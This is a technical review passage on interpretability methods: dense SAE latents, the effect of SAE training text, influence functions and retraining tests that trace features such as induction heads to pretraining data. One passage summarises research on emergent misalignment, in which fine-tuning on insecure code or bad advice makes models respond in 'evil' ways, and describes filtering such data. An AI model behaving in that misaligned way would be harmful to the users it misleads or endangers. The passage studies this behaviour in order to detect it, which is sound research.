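Some SAE latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, which is suspicious because SAEs are supposed to find sparse features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* defends these dense latents with an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the directions covered by an SAE's dense latents from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations and are not just a by-product of SAE training.

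This experiment alone cannot show that language-model training created those directions, since a random model's activations might also contain dense directions. The paper's evidence that the model uses these directions is more helpful. Some of these latents barely affect which token the model favours, but removing the direction of one of them greatly changed how evenly the model spread its probability over next tokens. The change was much smaller when the researchers held the model's normalisation step fixed, which suggests that the model uses the direction through that step.

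### How the SAE's text affects its latents

Even the selection of passages from a single corpus can affect how interpretable an SAE's features appear. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on random samples of activations with SAEs trained on samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The SAEs trained on varied samples had higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, while those trained on random samples had better reconstruction. The model was the same in each comparison, so a higher interpretability score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has clearer features.

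Changing the corpus used to train an SAE can have a large effect on its features, but the evidence so far is hard to interpret. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two sets of SAEs on Pythia-70M, one trained on RedPajama and one on the Pile. The two sets were similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 and almost unrelated at layers 2 and 4. However, the Pile SAEs were trained on 82 times as many tokens and had half as many active latents per token, and different seeds alone would cause some mismatch.

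Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to avoid using outside text. They reasoned that text unlike anything in the model's training data might produce latents that do not reflect the model's own features. They therefore prompted each model with only the token that marks the beginning of a text and trained SAEs on the text it generated.

The results were mixed. On Pythia-2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of latents when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% when they were trained on collections of instructions and answers. On Pythia-1.4B, two of the three instruction datasets did as well as the model's own text. In a comparison on five other models, SAEs trained on the Pile were always more stable than those trained on the model's own text, though sometimes only slightly.

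Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Self-generated text led to fewer of these than web text did in five of seven models. They attribute the two exceptions, both Pythia models, to the similarity between the web text and Pythia's training data.

Text generated by a model could be useful when the model's training data is secret. But researchers cannot use it to separate the influence of the model from that of the text, because a model's writing has similar statistics to its training corpus. With a fully open model, they can use the corpus itself.

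### Controls that an open corpus allows

A fully open model is easy to compare with an untrained version of itself. Pythia's step-0 weights are public, and anyone can re-randomise a trained model. The re-randomised version is useful as a second comparison because it keeps the overall scale of the trained weights. This may be why its SAEs resembled the trained model's SAEs more than the step-0 SAEs did.

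To test a particular latent, researchers could train SAEs on the trained and random versions of the model with the same text and settings. They could then run all the SAEs on new text and look for a latent from the random versions that is active on the same tokens as the latent being tested. Comparing directions would not work, because a random model's directions are arbitrary.

The apostrophe latent would probably have a counterpart in a random model. That would not undermine the removal experiment, but the latent's activity on apostrophes would then be no evidence of learning. The circle of months should be less likely to appear in a fully random model, which can represent "January" and "February" differently but has had no training that would place them next to each other.

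The second control is to train the SAE on the same batches as the model. The available SAEs for Olmo 3 were trained on other text, so a concept may have no latent only because it is rarer in that text than in Dolma 3. Training on a random sample of the model's batches would give the SAE the same mix of documents, cut into the same sequences.

When an SAE is trained on text like the model's training data, researchers cannot separate the effects of the two datasets. The Claude 3 Sonnet results had this problem, so researchers also need SAEs trained on different text.

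### A crossed design

The most direct way to separate the model's influence from that of the text used to train the SAE would be to vary both. Researchers would train two models with the same architecture and starting weights, one on corpus A and the other on corpus B. Corpus A might include many chess games and corpus B none, with everything else as similar as possible. They would then train two SAEs on each model, one using text from A and the other using text from B. They would run all four combinations on the same new text, including some chess, and check which SAEs have a latent for chess.

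No published study appears to have done this. The closest is a comparison by Cho and colleagues, who trained SAEs on two Pythia models with text written by each. The share of latents that matched between two seeds was:

| Model | Text from Pythia-1.4B | Text from Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Each model's latents were more stable with its own text. But both models were trained on the Pile, so the comparison doesn't vary the pretraining corpus. It also measures agreement between seeds, not which concepts have latents.

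In the full design, the possible outcomes would have different meanings:

| Where the chess latent appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With model A only, whichever text the SAE used | Model A learned the feature from its corpus |
| With text A only, whichever model the SAE used | The latent reflects the SAE's text |
| Only with model A and text A together | The model has to learn the concept, and the SAE needs enough examples to find it |
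| In all four combinations | Both models learned the concept from other text, or even a random model would give this latent |
| In none | The SAEs missed the feature, or neither model has it |

The third outcome is quite likely for rare concepts, because SAEs tend to miss rare features. To check that explanation, researchers could train an ordinary classifier to detect chess from the activations of model A and model B. If it works much better on model A, then model A has learned something that the SAE trained on text B missed. For the second and fourth outcomes, the step-0 version would show whether the latent requires any learning.

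Each combination would need several SAE seeds. If an SAE has a 42% chance of finding a feature, the feature's absence from one SAE means little, but five SAEs would all miss it only about 7% of the time. The models should have several seeds too, since chance could also affect what each one learns.

Researchers could then compare rates instead of single results. Let r be the share of SAEs that have the latent, with the model's corpus written first and the SAE's text second:

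effect of the model's corpus = ½(r_AA + r_AB) − ½(r_BA + r_BB)

effect of the SAE's text = ½(r_AA + r_BA) − ½(r_AB + r_BB)

Suppose the rates are 0.9 for AA, 0.7 for AB, 0.2 for BA and 0.1 for BB. The effect of the model's corpus is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the effect of the SAE's text is 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. The latent would then depend mostly on what the model learned from its corpus, although an SAE would also be somewhat more likely to find it if its text contained more chess.

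## Estimating which documents influenced a feature

A crossed design could show that a model learned a chess feature from its corpus, but not which documents in the corpus mattered. Retraining the model without each document in turn would identify them, but for Dolma 3 this would take about 1.26 billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of this retraining from the already trained model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

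### How an influence function works

Training searches for parameters θ that give a low average loss over the N documents of a corpus:

R(θ) = (L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)) ÷ N

L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, which is high when the model predicts the document's tokens badly. Suppose document z is given a small extra weight ε. Training would then minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the best parameters would shift by a small amount Δ. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) gives the standard derivation of this shift.

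The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is a list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero. The slopes of R are therefore zero before the extra weight is added, and the slopes of the new total must be zero afterwards. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the slopes of R by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each slope changes as each parameter changes. This gives:

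HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Now let f be any measurement on the model, such as its loss on a test sentence. The shift changes f by about ∇f · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence estimate:

influence of z on f = −∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇f

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would increase the measurement. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N. When the measurement is a loss, a helpful document has a negative score, so some papers reverse the sign.

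The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the corpus rises when the parameters change. For example, a toy model might have two parameters and a Hessian with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The feature's gradient is (1, 1), so the same small increase in either parameter strengthens the feature by the same amount.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | (−2, −1) | (−3, 0) |
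| Score if curvature is ignored | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Score with the inverse Hessian | 2/4 + 1/1 = 1.5 | 3/4 + 0/1 = 0.75 |

Without the Hessian, documents A and B have the same estimated influence. With it, A's estimate is larger, because B affects only the first parameter, while A also affects the second, which moves more easily. The average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so the other documents limit its movement more. In a corpus of a million documents, removing A would weaken the feature by only about 0.0000015, which is one reason such effects are hard to measure by retraining.

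### Approximating the Hessian

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For Pythia-70M, that is about 4.9 quadrillion entries, far too many to store the matrix or invert it. Recent studies mostly approximate it with K-FAC or its corrected version, EK-FAC.

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that each layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. It can then approximate the layer's curvature from two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each matrix has 262,144 entries, whereas the layer's part of the full Hessian has about 69 billion.

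In the simplest case, K-FAC estimates a weight's curvature by multiplying the average squared input by the average squared output gradient. If the squared values are 4 and 6 on half the tokens and both zero on the rest, their averages are 2 and 3, so the estimate is 6, but the average of the products is 12. EK-FAC reduces such errors by keeping the directions that K-FAC finds and measuring the curvature along each one from the gradients of individual examples.

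Researchers can calculate H⁻¹∇f once per measurement and reuse it for every document, but they need the loss gradient of each document they want to rank.

### Changing the measurement from an output to a feature

Studies usually measure the model's loss on a test sentence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that this favours documents that resemble the sentence in wording, even when researchers care about a broader concept. Nothing in the derivation requires the measurement to be a loss, however. For a feature with direction v, it can be the feature's activation on a test text x:

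f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) is the model's activation at the feature's layer. The gradient of f gives how to change each parameter to strengthen the feature on that text. The rest of the formula stays the same.

For an SAE latent, v is the encoder direction. The SAE's ReLU makes the gradient zero wherever the latent is inactive, so every document would have a score of zero on a text that doesn't activate the latent.

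The choice of measurement also affects which documents rank highest. A document that makes all activations larger would increase the latent's activation on all texts without making it respond more specifically to its concept. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring the latent's average activation on texts that contain the concept minus its average on similar texts that don't.

### Attributing attention heads in Pythia and OLMo-2

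Chen and colleagues narrow the calculation further with Mechanistic Data Attribution, which takes the document gradient, the Hessian and the measurement gradient with respect to the parameters of only one component.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied induction heads. Attention heads move information between tokens, and induction heads use this to continue repeated text. If a passage contains "A B" and later another "A", the head finds the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next. To measure this, they gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens and calculated how much the head's output favoured the correct next token.

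They trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and saved frequent checkpoints around the time the heads formed. They then scored every training sample from that period. For the smallest model, this was 1,024,000 samples from 1,000 steps.

The highest-ranked samples were extremely repetitive, including LaTeX (a typesetting language), XML files, computer code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense, because copying earlier text is most useful when text repeats. The pattern would have been hard to discover by counting mentions of a concept, since few of these documents are about repetition.

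The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, so the other 90% accounted for at least half. Influential samples also appeared evenly throughout the period instead of clustering just before the head formed. This suggests that the head developed from a large amount of ordinary training text rather than a few decisive documents.

Two checks support the ranking. Samples that ranked highly for one induction head tended to rank highly for other induction heads, but their scores were about ten times lower for most of the remaining heads. Deleting the top samples during training slowed the formation of the head and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same with random samples had little effect.

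Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples included repeated phrase templates, tables of months and values, lists of search queries, and fragments of HTML. These samples suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition, but the evidence is weak. Only a few samples are displayed, and one just repeats a phrase about chewable magnesium tablets with small misspellings. OLMo-2 was also trained on a different corpus from Pythia, and Chen and colleagues did not retrain the OLMo-2 models to check the ranking.

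### Influence on the model and influence on the SAE

The appendices of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* include a preliminary test on two SAE latents for Pythia-70M. The top-ranked samples for latent 9500 contain mathematical expressions in LaTeX, and those for latent 31939 contain many line breaks. These rankings look plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test them by retraining.

There is also a question of what the rankings measure. For SAE features, the appendices list the latent's own encoder and decoder weights as the relevant parameters. These weights belong to the SAE and not to the language model. A score calculated from them estimates how a document would change the SAE. An origin claim requires a different calculation:

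| | Influence on the model | Influence on the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that can change | The language model's weights | The SAE's weights |
| What stays fixed | The latent's direction | The language model |
| Training loss | Error in predicting the next token | Reconstruction error and sparsity penalty |
| Relevant documents | The model's pretraining data | The text used to train the SAE |
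| Question it addresses | Which documents taught the model the feature | Which documents gave the SAE this latent |

A small exploratory study posted on a forum estimated how much documents influenced the SAE. It used 10,000 documents from the Pile and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each of 20 latents, the author compared the 200 most influential documents with the 200 that activated the latent most. The overlap (documents on both lists divided by documents on either) averaged 0.47, or about 128 shared documents, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

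The author warns that this result is partly circular. The measurement was the latent's activation on the documents that activated it most, so those documents helped define what counted as influential. A high overlap was also easier to achieve with only 10,000 candidates than it would be across a whole corpus.

A further experiment avoided the circularity by measuring the similarity between two latents' decoder directions, which doesn't require choosing test documents. For one pair, both latents activated on the same double hyphens in the document estimated to increase this similarity the most. But the author found no such consistent pattern across 50 pairs.

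Estimates of influence on the model keep the latent's direction fixed, but a model retrained on different data might represent the same concept along another direction. The fixed latent would then respond less, even if the model had learned the concept equally well.

*Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) inserts an SAE into a language model and divides a training example's influence on an answer among the SAE's latents. This can indicate which features connect the example to the answer, but it can't explain how those features formed, because the calculation holds fixed the layers that produce the latents' inputs.

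### Concept Influence and a faster shortcut

Kowal and colleagues tested feature-based influence on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics, depending on the dataset.

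They measured each example's influence on a direction associated with "evil" responses, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated the new responses. For all four datasets on Qwen2.5-7B, this method separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on a small subset with the highest influence scores produced a score roughly ten times higher.

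These results show that influence on a direction can help predict behaviour after fine-tuning, but they are less informative about where features come from. Most of the directions were probes, which researchers build for a concept chosen in advance, and the final ratings measured the model's responses, not the activation of the direction. The model may also have represented the concept before fine-tuning, in which case the fine-tuning data only strengthened or redirected it.

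Kowal and colleagues also derive a much faster method by simplifying the formula in steps. First, they ignore curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Then they assume that a change in the parameters affects activations on the training text and the test text in the same way. The score becomes:

−v · ∇ₐL(z)

Here ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation instead of the parameters. A positive score means that lowering the loss on the document would push the activation along v. Next, they replace the gradient with the difference between the activation on the training answer and the activation on the model's own answer to the same prompt. Finally, they drop the model's own answer, leaving:

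v · a(z)

This last version, called Vector Filter, scores a document by how strongly it already activates the feature. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, about 20 times faster than the full method, which took 1,170 seconds. These times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real saving is larger.

The shortcut worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the behaviour of interest. On OASST1, which contains assistant-style conversations written by people, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the 5% of the data that the shortcut selected improved instruction-following as much as fine-tuning on the full dataset, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the shortcut sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, where flawed answers contain little that looks evil.

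Documents that activate a feature are not necessarily the ones that produced it. The shortcut's final formula leaves out how training on a document would change the model, so using it to confirm a feature's origin would assume that the activating documents produced the feature.

### How training examples change the link between features and refusal

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace a relationship between features and behaviour to training data. They took 75 SAE latents from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and fitted a linear formula that weights each latent's activation on a prompt to predict how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't".

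They simulated one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples instead of using an inverse Hessian. They measured how the step changed the activations and the probability of refusal, then calculated how the formula's weights would change. In one example, the model refuses to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, training on it strengthened the link between refusal and a latent for violent scenes. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a latent about religious and ethnic groups, and pushed a latent for copyright requests towards compliance.

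Such a change doesn't have to involve the feature itself. The weight for the latent about religious and ethnic groups moved more after harmful prompts with refusals than after harmless prompts with helpful answers, although both kinds of example changed the latent's activation by similar amounts. The difference came mainly from the probability of refusal. The method can therefore help explain how a feature becomes associated with a behaviour, but a large score doesn't show that the example created or altered the feature.

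The formula also describes the model only roughly. It predicted refusal correctly for 64% to 70% of prompts, and in one of the three main tests this was less than two percentage points better than always giving the most common answer. After people reviewed the flagged examples and removed the ones they considered misdirected, fine-tuning on the rest gave 84% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for all 200 examples. Habibi and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of random examples, so the improvement may not be due to the method.

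### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the model

Checking whether the top documents are about the right topic can be a misleading test of an influence ranking, as research on facts shows. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and estimated the influence of all 365 million of its documents on the model's answers to factual questions. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature, and scales all gradients to the same length so that long documents do not dominate.

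"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" first compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. Each method retrieved ten sentences for each of 5,415 facts. The paper measured a sentence's effect by training the finished model on it for one step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Source of the sentences | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average increase in the answer's probability |
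|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41% |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | Not applicable | 0.52% |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact, but worse at finding sentences that change the model's answer. Even the annotated sentences changed the answer less than the ones TrackStar retrieved. Chang and colleagues found the same difference when they searched all of C4.

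Many of the influential documents provide indirect evidence. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top document was about a different person named Alemayehu. The model may have used the name to guess the country. A passage saying that someone was born in Amsterdam supported the answer that their native language was Dutch. But some results were noise, such as a podcast about comics and films that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

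The one-step test somewhat favours TrackStar, because both depend on how a document's gradient would change the finished model. It also measures what the finished model would learn from a sentence, which may differ from what the model learned when the fact first appeared in training. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a feature's document ranking by topic alone. The top documents for a chess feature might be tournament reports, but they might also be tables or lists that taught the model a more general pattern the feature depends on.

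### What the estimates miss

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training language models before then. The Hessian may also have directions with zero or negative curvature. Researchers commonly deal with this by damping, which means adding a small constant to the curvature, but this changes the scores. In the toy example, adding 1 to both curvatures lowers document A's score from 1.5 to 0.9 and document B's from 0.75 to 0.6, so A scores 1.5 times as high as B instead of twice as high.

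Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that practical influence functions approximate the result of adjusting the finished model while keeping it close to its current state, rather than the result of retraining without a document. The two results could differ greatly for a document that affected the model early and changed the direction of later training.

A related problem is that once a model has learned something well, the documents that taught it produce only small gradients. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why TrackStar found fewer supporting documents for the most common facts than for moderately common ones. Pythia may have learned the apostrophe feature early because apostrophes are so common, so an estimate from the final checkpoint could miss the documents that mattered most. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring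 samples from the period when the heads formed, which requires intermediate checkpoints and the order of the training data.

Influence functions also score documents one at a time. If a hundred documents contain the same pattern, removing any one may have almost no effect, although removing all of them would prevent the model from learning it. Adding up the hundred scores would underestimate the effect of the group.

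Limiting the calculation to one component leaves out a document's effects on earlier layers. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier head that records which token came before each position. A document that improves the earlier head also helps the induction head, but the restricted calculation does not count this. Chen and colleagues considered summing influence along the whole path but argue that this would add noise and make it hard to tell which head a document had affected. Calculating a feature's gradient across all the model's weights would include earlier layers but would take much more computation.

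Estimating influence already takes considerable computing resources. Tracing a head took 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 384 for OLMo-2-7B. Chang and colleagues can reuse their stored gradients for new questions, but the index takes up 87 terabytes. Many studies therefore score only a sample of the corpus, and their rankings miss any influential documents outside it.

### Tests against actual retraining

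A common test measures how well influence scores predict the results of training on different subsets of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes such a test for GPT-2, using 100 random halves of a small Wikipedia dataset. Adding up the influence scores of the text blocks in each half gives a predicted loss. The test result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual losses of models trained on each half. This tests the combined effect of many documents, so a method could do well without identifying the effect of any particular one.

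Testing individual documents requires many more runs, because chance differences between runs can hide the small effect of one document. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that removes 50 training sequences one at a time and repeats each run with 50 random seeds. This takes 2,550 runs, including those with no sequence removed, even though the model is the smallest GPT-2 and the training set has only 1,024 sequences. An equivalent test on Olmo 3's pretraining data would be impossible in practice.

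Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a more manageable approach in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have been important. The researchers then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences.

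Each test compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version. The share of the top ten that came from the removed set varied widely:

| Pattern or fact | Best result for the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | 51% |
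| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts in a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts in Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC gave the best results for all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar gave the best results for facts. Ignoring curvature was consistently the weakest approach. But for "himself" and "herself", keyword search found sentences from the removed set every time, because those sentences contain the words.

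Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to match "himself" with "boy". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two terms, while 19% mentioned both. The method also gave high ranks to very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length. They used only one random seed per model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

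Dai and colleagues tested the indirect evidence for grammar by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences did. However, Dai and colleagues caution that the scores do not predict the size of the effect. A ranking may therefore be a good guide to which documents to investigate even if individual scores are unreliable.

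Removing whole documents can also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in Pythia-160M. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out 50% of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Some documents had high influence scores because of common function words or a few unusual tokens in otherwise harmless text. Selecting short toxic passages instead, and discouraging the model from learning them, reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

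None of these experiments measures an SAE latent before and after pretraining on different data. The tests on attention heads come closer, but a head has its own parameters in the language model, whereas a latent's direction depends on parameters throughout the earlier layers.

### An example at the level of a capability

Researchers can also use influence functions to attribute a whole capability to broad categories of text. Matlin and Chakraborty at Georgia Tech studied Olmo 3's ability to reason about people's feelings and intentions. Ai2 reports that they sampled about 5.68 million documents, less than 0.5% of Dolma 3, across 576 categories. They estimated each document's influence on four benchmarks and combined the scores by category.

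Social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life. Knowledge of social science had a profile much closer to those of science and mathematics. Category averages should be less sensitive to errors in individual scores, but they can hide documents with opposite effects.

To test the result, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further to "unlearn" the literary documents ranked most influential. Its score on the social reasoning benchmark fell more than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports the ranking within literature, but Matlin and colleagues call unlearning an imperfect proxy for training without the documents, because suppressed abilities can return and unlearning can damage related knowledge.

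The study also doesn't identify which features connect literature to social reasoning. Researchers could investigate this by keeping the same documents and categories but replacing the benchmark score with the activation of a latent, such as one for embarrassment. If literature ranked highly for both the score and the activation, the latent would be a plausible link between literature and social reasoning. Researchers could then remove the latent from the model's activations to test whether the benchmark score depends on it.

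## Removing or adding training data and retraining

Influence estimates predict how a model would differ if its training data had been different, while retraining on changed data shows the actual difference. If two training runs are identical except for one set of documents, any difference between the finished models beyond chance must come from those documents. This makes retraining the most direct test of an origin claim. It doesn't rely on an approximate Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum of the loss.

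Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most published tests use small models or short stretches of training. Some measured attention heads or linear probes, and others measured only the model's answers. None appears to have measured an SAE latent.

### How to run a retraining test

Researchers first use a search, a classifier or influence scores to select the documents they suspect are responsible. Deleting these would shift later documents into earlier batches, so the retraining run would also differ from the original in data order. Masking and replacement avoid this. A masked document stays in its batch but contributes nothing to the loss, which leaves the model with less text to learn from. Replacement puts other text in the same positions, which keeps the amount of training constant, but the new text could have effects of its own.

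Researchers can also mask the loss on single tokens, which still serve as context for later ones. Masking "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris, on the Seine" would stop the model from learning to predict "Paris" there, but it could still learn that "the Seine" may follow "Paris".

Both runs need the same starting weights, data order and settings. A third run should remove the same number of randomly chosen documents, because losing 10% of the data might weaken a feature whatever the documents were about. The estimated effect is:

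effect = average score after targeted removal − average score after random removal

The score can be any measurement of the feature, as long as researchers take it the same way on every model. The averages are over several random seeds.

In an invented example, a classifier that reads a concept from the activations has an accuracy of 0.90 in models trained on all the data, 0.89 after random removal and 0.74 after targeted removal. The effect of targeted removal relative to random removal is therefore −0.15. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, then with three seeds per condition the standard error of the effect is 0.03 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.024. An effect of −0.15 would be clear, but an effect of −0.02 could easily be due to chance.

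Five seeds for each of these three conditions would require 15 runs. With the smallest Olmicro model, those runs would take about two weeks on one eight-GPU machine.

The size of the change also matters. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a mixture of data are different experiments, and that an estimate of one effect does not establish the others. Influence scores estimate the effect of a very small change in weight, so they may poorly predict the effect of removing a tenth of the data.

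### Deleting and duplicating samples in Pythia

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed retraining tests of individual model components. They trained the four smallest Pythia models with the original settings, data order and seeds, and changed the data around the time the target heads formed. To delete samples, they masked the gradients of those with the highest influence scores. To duplicate samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. For induction heads, which continue repeated text, they used these numbers:

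| Model | Training steps studied | Samples in those steps | Deleted | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1000–1999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The deletions covered just under 10% of the samples in each case. Chen and colleagues also tested previous-token heads, the earlier heads that induction heads rely on. For these, the deletions ranged from 1.4% of samples in Pythia-160M to 9.8% in Pythia-31M.

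To score an induction head, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much of the head's attention went to the token that had followed it in the first copy. The score is the average of these measurements, with a maximum of 1. In these models, it rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 as the head formed.

Deleting the top-ranked samples delayed or suppressed this rise, and duplicating them brought it forward. Deleting or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect. Because attention alone doesn't prove that a head affects predictions, Chen and colleagues also switched off the induction head in Pythia-14M and measured how much the score of the correct next token fell. Ranking the training runs by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by attention score.

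The influence ranking could just have picked out text with many repeated phrases. To check, the team built a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the top-ranked samples, and matched it for domain and entropy. Adding this set had a smaller effect than adding the top-ranked samples, so something else about those samples must matter too, though the experiment doesn't identify what.

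The added samples can be synthetic. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples for Pythia-14M, then write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16%, depending on the model. In Pythia-14M, it rose from 0.432 to 0.485. Patterns from Pythia-14M's samples worked better on Pythia-160M than patterns from Pythia-160M's own samples.

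The effect of changing the training data is harder to measure in larger models. In Pythia-14M, changing the data moved most heads' scores in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 and that head stopped behaving as an induction head, while other heads became stronger. A researcher who tracked only that head might conclude that the model had lost the ability, when other heads were now doing some of what that head had done.

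The team checked the ranking of samples across random seeds. But the retraining followed Pythia's original seeds, so it is harder to judge how much the results would vary between runs.

### Why the deleted samples were not necessary

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the deleted samples affect how quickly the heads form. Their stronger claim, that the samples are necessary for the heads to develop, is less well supported because the heads eventually reached similar scores after either deletion or duplication. Chen and colleagues themselves call the final formation of the heads a collective property of the training data.

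A sample-swapping experiment also suggests that no particular sample was essential. In Pythia-14M, the team replaced the high-influence samples from steps 1400 to 1500 with high-influence samples from earlier, slightly earlier or later in training. Replacements from all three periods worked, whereas random replacements gave a score that differed by more than three standard errors.

In another test, the team masked a random 95% of all samples, and the induction score still rose. The remaining 5% had about the same mix of text, including repetitive samples, so it would have pushed the weights in roughly the same direction with more noise. The test therefore shows that the head can develop from far less data, but not that it can develop without repetitive data.

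The targeted deletions also can't show whether the heads need repetition, because they removed only the top-ranked samples, and the rest still accounted for at least half of the total influence. To find out, researchers would have to remove nearly all of the repetition from the training data.

### Removing most of the repetition

Three other studies reduced repetition much more thoroughly. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) changed how much certain tokens counted in the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) masked every token that a model could predict by copying. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) trained models on text selected for its amount of repetition.

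| Study | Model size | Reduction in repetition | Result for induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 14M to 160M | Masked the top 10% of samples or fewer while the heads formed | Slower formation, similar final scores |
| Wang and Murfet | 3M | Gave no weight to tokens associated with induction | Almost none formed |
| Şahin and colleagues | 1B | Masked all tokens predictable by copying, 31.7% of the total | Strong heads fell from 12 to 1 |
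| Aoyama and colleagues | 50M | Used text in which 30% of passages repeat a pair of tokens | None formed |

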